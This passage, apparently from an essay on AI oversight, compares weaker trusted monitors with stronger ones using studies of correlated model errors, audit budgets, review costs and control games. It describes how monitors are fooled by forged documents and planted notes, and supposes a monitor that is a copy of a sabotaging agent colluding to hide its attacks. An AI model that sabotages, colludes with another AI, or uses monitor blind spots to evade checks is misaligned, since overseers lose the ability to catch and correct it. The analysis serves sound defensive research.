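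Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models were more similar to each other. They also had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. All nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

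Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend on two public leaderboards. On one of them, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Errors overlapped more between accurate models than between inaccurate ones, even when the models came from different companies. Models of similar size also had more overlap. Majority voting does little to correct shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model was right on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

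These are exam questions, whereas a safety verdict has only two possible values. For monitors, the important question is whether they miss the same attacks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% were missed by both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Yang also paired one of the judges with 174 fixed pattern-matching rules for text. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% were missed by both the rules and the judge, about what independent errors would give.

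A monitor's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to another monitor. Yang added a pack of rules about cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that all three judges had missed. The rules also missed 53% of a set of actions they had not been written for. An attacker who knew the rules could word an action to avoid them all, though no attacker in the study tried to.

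Two models' errors overlap more as both become more accurate, so a weaker monitor probably shares fewer blind spots with a strong agent. But it also has more blind spots of its own, and none of these studies measured whether the reduced overlap makes up for them.

### Paying for a capability gap with review

A user who accepts a weaker monitor can compensate by lowering its threshold and having people review more flags. In the two-bell-curve model, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor with a separation of 3 misses 25% of harmful items and one with a separation of 2 misses 63%. For the weaker monitor to miss only 25%, its threshold has to fall by one standard deviation, from 2.33 to 1.33. About 9.2% of harmless items score above the lower threshold, so there are roughly nine times as many false alarms.

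The general rule is simple. If the stronger monitor has a false-alarm rate of α and the two separations differ by g, the weaker monitor matches its miss rate when

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(z(1 − α) − g)

Only the difference between the separations matters. The table gives the false-alarm rate that the weaker monitor needs, with the multiple of the original rate in brackets.

| Stronger monitor's false-alarm rate | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
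|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% (2.5×) | 26% (5×) | 64% (13×) |
| 1% | 3.4% (3×) | 9.2% (9×) | 37% (37×) |
| 0.1% | 0.5% (5×) | 1.8% (18×) | 14% (138×) |

The multiple grows quickly as the budget gets stricter. For a gap of 1, a user who starts by reviewing 0.1% of harmless items ends up reviewing 1.8%, though some organisations could still handle that many flags.

If each flag takes three minutes to review, a false-alarm rate of 1% for the agent that performs 100,000 actions a week means 50 hours of reviewing false alarms each week, which is one or two people's work. At 9.2%, the reviews take about 460 hours, or 13 people working 35 hours each.

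The rule still holds if harmful scores spread more widely than harmless ones, provided they do so equally for both monitors and g is the gap between the two averages, measured in units of the harmless spread. But it depends on how quickly the harmless scores thin out near the threshold. If more of them lie far from the average than a bell curve predicts, the multiple could be quite different.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every real attack among the flags. Suppose they recognise 90% of flagged attacks when the stronger monitor produces 1,000 flags, and 60% when the weaker one produces 9,000. Both monitors flag the same share of attacks, but the organisation stops 68% of all attacks with the stronger monitor and 45% with the weaker one. These figures are invented, but the effect is plausible, since Anthropic's testers blocked fewer planted commands the longer they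 worked.

Whoever receives an alert must also be able to act on it. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) simulated the sale of a used car between two language models. A monitor with 2 billion parameters read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when the seller was hiding a fault in the transmission. Buyers walked away from the sale more often when they had the monitor, but less capable buyers often accepted a bad deal even after a warning.

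### Attacks that no affordable threshold recovers

Attacks that a monitor never notices score like harmless items, so reviewing more items does little to catch them. Suppose a monitor fails to notice 30% of attacks and has a separation of 2 on the rest. The user would have to let it flag about 32% of harmless items to bring its overall miss rate down to 25%, compared with 9% if it noticed every attack. A miss rate of 10% would require flagging at least two thirds of harmless items, however well the monitor separates the attacks it notices from harmless items. A figure of 30% is plausible, since the weakest monitors that Ben-Levi and colleagues tested without hints left the harmful step out of their selections in about a third of attacks.

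Ties at the top of the scale cause the same problem. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on runs in which an agent met a prompt injection, and counted a run as harmless if the agent refused the injected instruction. Two monitors that judged the content of the conversation gave their highest score to 63% and 86% of the harmless runs, so even the strictest threshold could not keep either one within a 10% limit on false positives.

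In some settings, a user can adjust a monitor's caution as results come in. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that does this after every step. With a target of 10% violations, weaker overseers held a stronger agent to 9.7% in a coding task and 10.9% in a set of text-based games. The method's guarantee assumes that someone observes the outcome of each step, which fails for covert sabotage because its outcome may stay hidden for months.

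### How the cost of a weaker monitor varies with the task

The size of the gap in separation depends on the task as well as on the two models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of different strength play four games in which a guard tries to stop an attacker. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, which gives

chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's score − guard's score) / 400))

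For each game, the researchers gave every model one score as a guard and another as an attacker, and plotted these scores against the model's general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots. The slope of the line for guard scores shows how much the guard score drops when a user chooses a weaker model. Suppose guard and attacker are evenly matched, and the user switches to a guard 200 points weaker in general ability. The guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24% if the slope is 1, but only to 47% if the slope is 0.1.

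The slopes differed a good deal between games. In one, the attacker hid a flaw in a program and the guard had to find it. The guard's line was nearly flat, so a weaker guard did almost as well as a strong one. The attacker's line was steep, mainly because better attackers more often produced a flaw that worked, though their working flaws were no harder to spot. In a debate game, where a judge listened to two debaters and picked a side, stronger judges did better but stronger debaters gained no advantage.

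Engels and colleagues also considered a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, up to a model 400 points above the first. The chain works only if every link succeeds. With the best number of links, the estimated chance of success was 9.4% in a simulated escape from a laboratory, 10.0% for the hidden flaws, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing.

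These were simplified games with models from 2025 or earlier, and they measured win rates rather than miss rates at a set audit budget. The slopes are still a good reason not to assume that a general ranking of models will predict how much worse a weaker monitor would do at a particular job.

### Making the choice

Choosing a monitor starts with working out how serious each error is and how many flags people can review. It helps to convert the false-alarm rate into alarms per day, as *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) does for industrial plants, where a 1% rate means about 29 false alarms a day.

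How far to lower the threshold then depends on how much harm a missed attack could do. If ten of the agent's 100,000 weekly actions are harmful, moving the weaker monitor from 1% to 9.2% false alarms catches about four more attacks and adds about 8,200 false alarms. That is roughly 2,200 extra reviews, or 110 hours of work, for each additional attack caught. The extra work would be worthwhile if an attack could destroy a company's data, but not if it could only delete a temporary file. A user may therefore want different thresholds for different actions. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors for agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, likewise recommends two settings, one that keeps costs low and one that catches as much as possible without making most flags false alarms.

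Next, the user should measure each candidate's misses at that budget. AUROC is a poor substitute. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compares two monitors with AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.945. With false alarms limited to 5%, they caught 38% and 50% of harmful cases, respectively. With a 10% limit, they caught 67% and 65%, so the order reversed. Their actual false-alarm rates were below the limits and differed from each other, which explains some of the difference in catch rates.

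Measuring misses separately for each type of harm is also important. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), monitors missed few violations of safety rules and permissions, but raised many false alarms in this category when the prompt asked for evidence. For sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, the monitors raised few false alarms but missed many cases. Averaging the two categories would hide this difference. Small samples make separate measurement difficult, because a monitor that misses none of 20 attacks of one type could still have a true miss rate of 14%.

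It should be hard to recognise the test attacks by anything other than their harm. In *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, Debsarkar and Nahata (2026) examined a standard set of programs with and without hidden flaws. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs outscored 20 of 24 language models used as monitors. Language models had written the flawed programs and people had written the others, so the classifier could do well by recognising the author's style. Debsarkar and Nahata do not show that the language models relied on this shortcut, but a user who runs the same classifier on a test set will find out whether the shortcut exists there.

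The user should then repeat the measurements in the languages and settings where the monitor will run, because translating a text can change the monitor's verdict, and a threshold set on old traffic may not suit new traffic.

If the weaker monitor still misses too much, better instructions or more information may fix this more cheaply than a more capable model would. One of the two monitors that could not meet Pramod and colleagues' budget had an AUROC of 0.52 on prompt injections, little better than guessing. When they told the same model to rate the agent's current action instead of the content of the conversation, its AUROC rose to 0.985 and it caught 99.7% of the attacks within the budget. Stating the rules an action might break had a similar effect on the permission checkers in coding agents.

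These changes are not always enough. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that weak monitors, even with hints, are not effective enough against clever attacks to make the final decision at a very low false-alarm rate. They suggest using several of them as an early layer that passes suspicious runs on. The last choice is therefore whether the monitor will work alone or screen for another monitor. A screening monitor can flag far more harmless items than one working alone, but it needs a low miss rate.

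If several monitors share the work, they should not all depend on the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested twelve small models that approved or blocked payments after reading an invoice, the company's record of the supplier or the supplier's own portal. A forged document fooled only the monitors that read it, however many there were. A rule that required approvals based on at least two sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule was equally safe but blocked 7.4%. One attack could still leave every approving monitor dependent on a single source. Adding a simple program that compared the payment details fixed this for the attacks Zanolini measured.

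### The case for a stronger monitor

Outsiders may be able to manipulate even a trusted monitor. Zanolini also planted notes in the agent's explanation of a payment, such as a false warning that the supplier was under investigation. The small models followed these notes and blocked correct payments, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored all but one. The large open model DeepSeek-V3.2 also followed the notes, so size alone does not explain the difference. The stronger models' advantage was in avoiding false alarms, and forged documents could still make them approve a fraud.

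A stronger monitor may also catch more attacks even if its users do not fully trust it. Suppose the stronger monitor has a separation of 3, the trusted one has a separation of 2, and reviewers can handle a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table compares three arrangements. In the last, each monitor is set to a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and a flag from either one triggers a review.

| Arrangement | Misses if the stronger monitor is honest | Misses if it covers for the attacker |
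|---|---|---|
| Trusted monitor alone | 63% | 63% |
| Stronger monitor alone | 25% | 100% |
| Both, with half the budget each | 24–34% | 72% |

The range in the last row depends on how much the two monitors' misses overlap. The lower figure applies if their errors are independent, and the higher one applies if the trusted monitor catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

On these figures, the stronger monitor alone misses fewer attacks on average unless the chance that it covers for the attacker is above about 50%. This is the chance given that an attack is taking place, so it can exceed 50% even when the model is probably not a saboteur. Suppose a company puts the probability that its newest model is a saboteur at 5% and uses a second copy of the model as the monitor. If the model sabotages something, it is a saboteur, and the second copy may well cover for it, so the relevant chance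 could be close to 100%.

If the attack comes from outside, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, the copy has no obvious motive to hide it, and the figure stays low. The argument for a weaker monitor is therefore strong for sabotage by the agent, but much weaker for prompt injection, misuse by users and honest mistakes. A stronger model from another developer is an intermediate case, because it is less likely to share the agent's goals but may share its blind spots.

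Using both monitors limits the worst case with modest drawbacks, as long as the stronger one can only add flags. If the stronger monitor is a second stage that can dismiss the trusted monitor's flags, it can also dismiss flags on real attacks, so the worst case is no longer limited.

To compare the two options properly, a user would need to know each monitor's miss rate at the audit budget for each type of harm, the overlap between their misses, and the chance that the stronger monitor deliberately fails to report an attack it has recognised. Tests with planted attacks can measure the first two. The third is much harder to measure, because a monitor that would hide real attacks might still report planted ones whenever it detected a possible test.

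One approach is to check whether a monitor's performance drops more on attacks by its own model than an unrelated monitor's does. Debsarkar and Nahata's results allow a rough version of this check. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a Claude Sonnet 5 monitor caught 78% of the flaws planted by older models and 61% of those planted by Sonnet 5. Its AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.904. The AUROC of Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written none of the programs, also fell, from 0.850 to 0.822, so Sonnet 5's flaws may be harder for any monitor to find. Sonnet 5's drop was larger by about 0.03, but with only 54 problems that could easily be chance. Both monitors also come from the same developer, so the comparison would not reveal a tendency they share.
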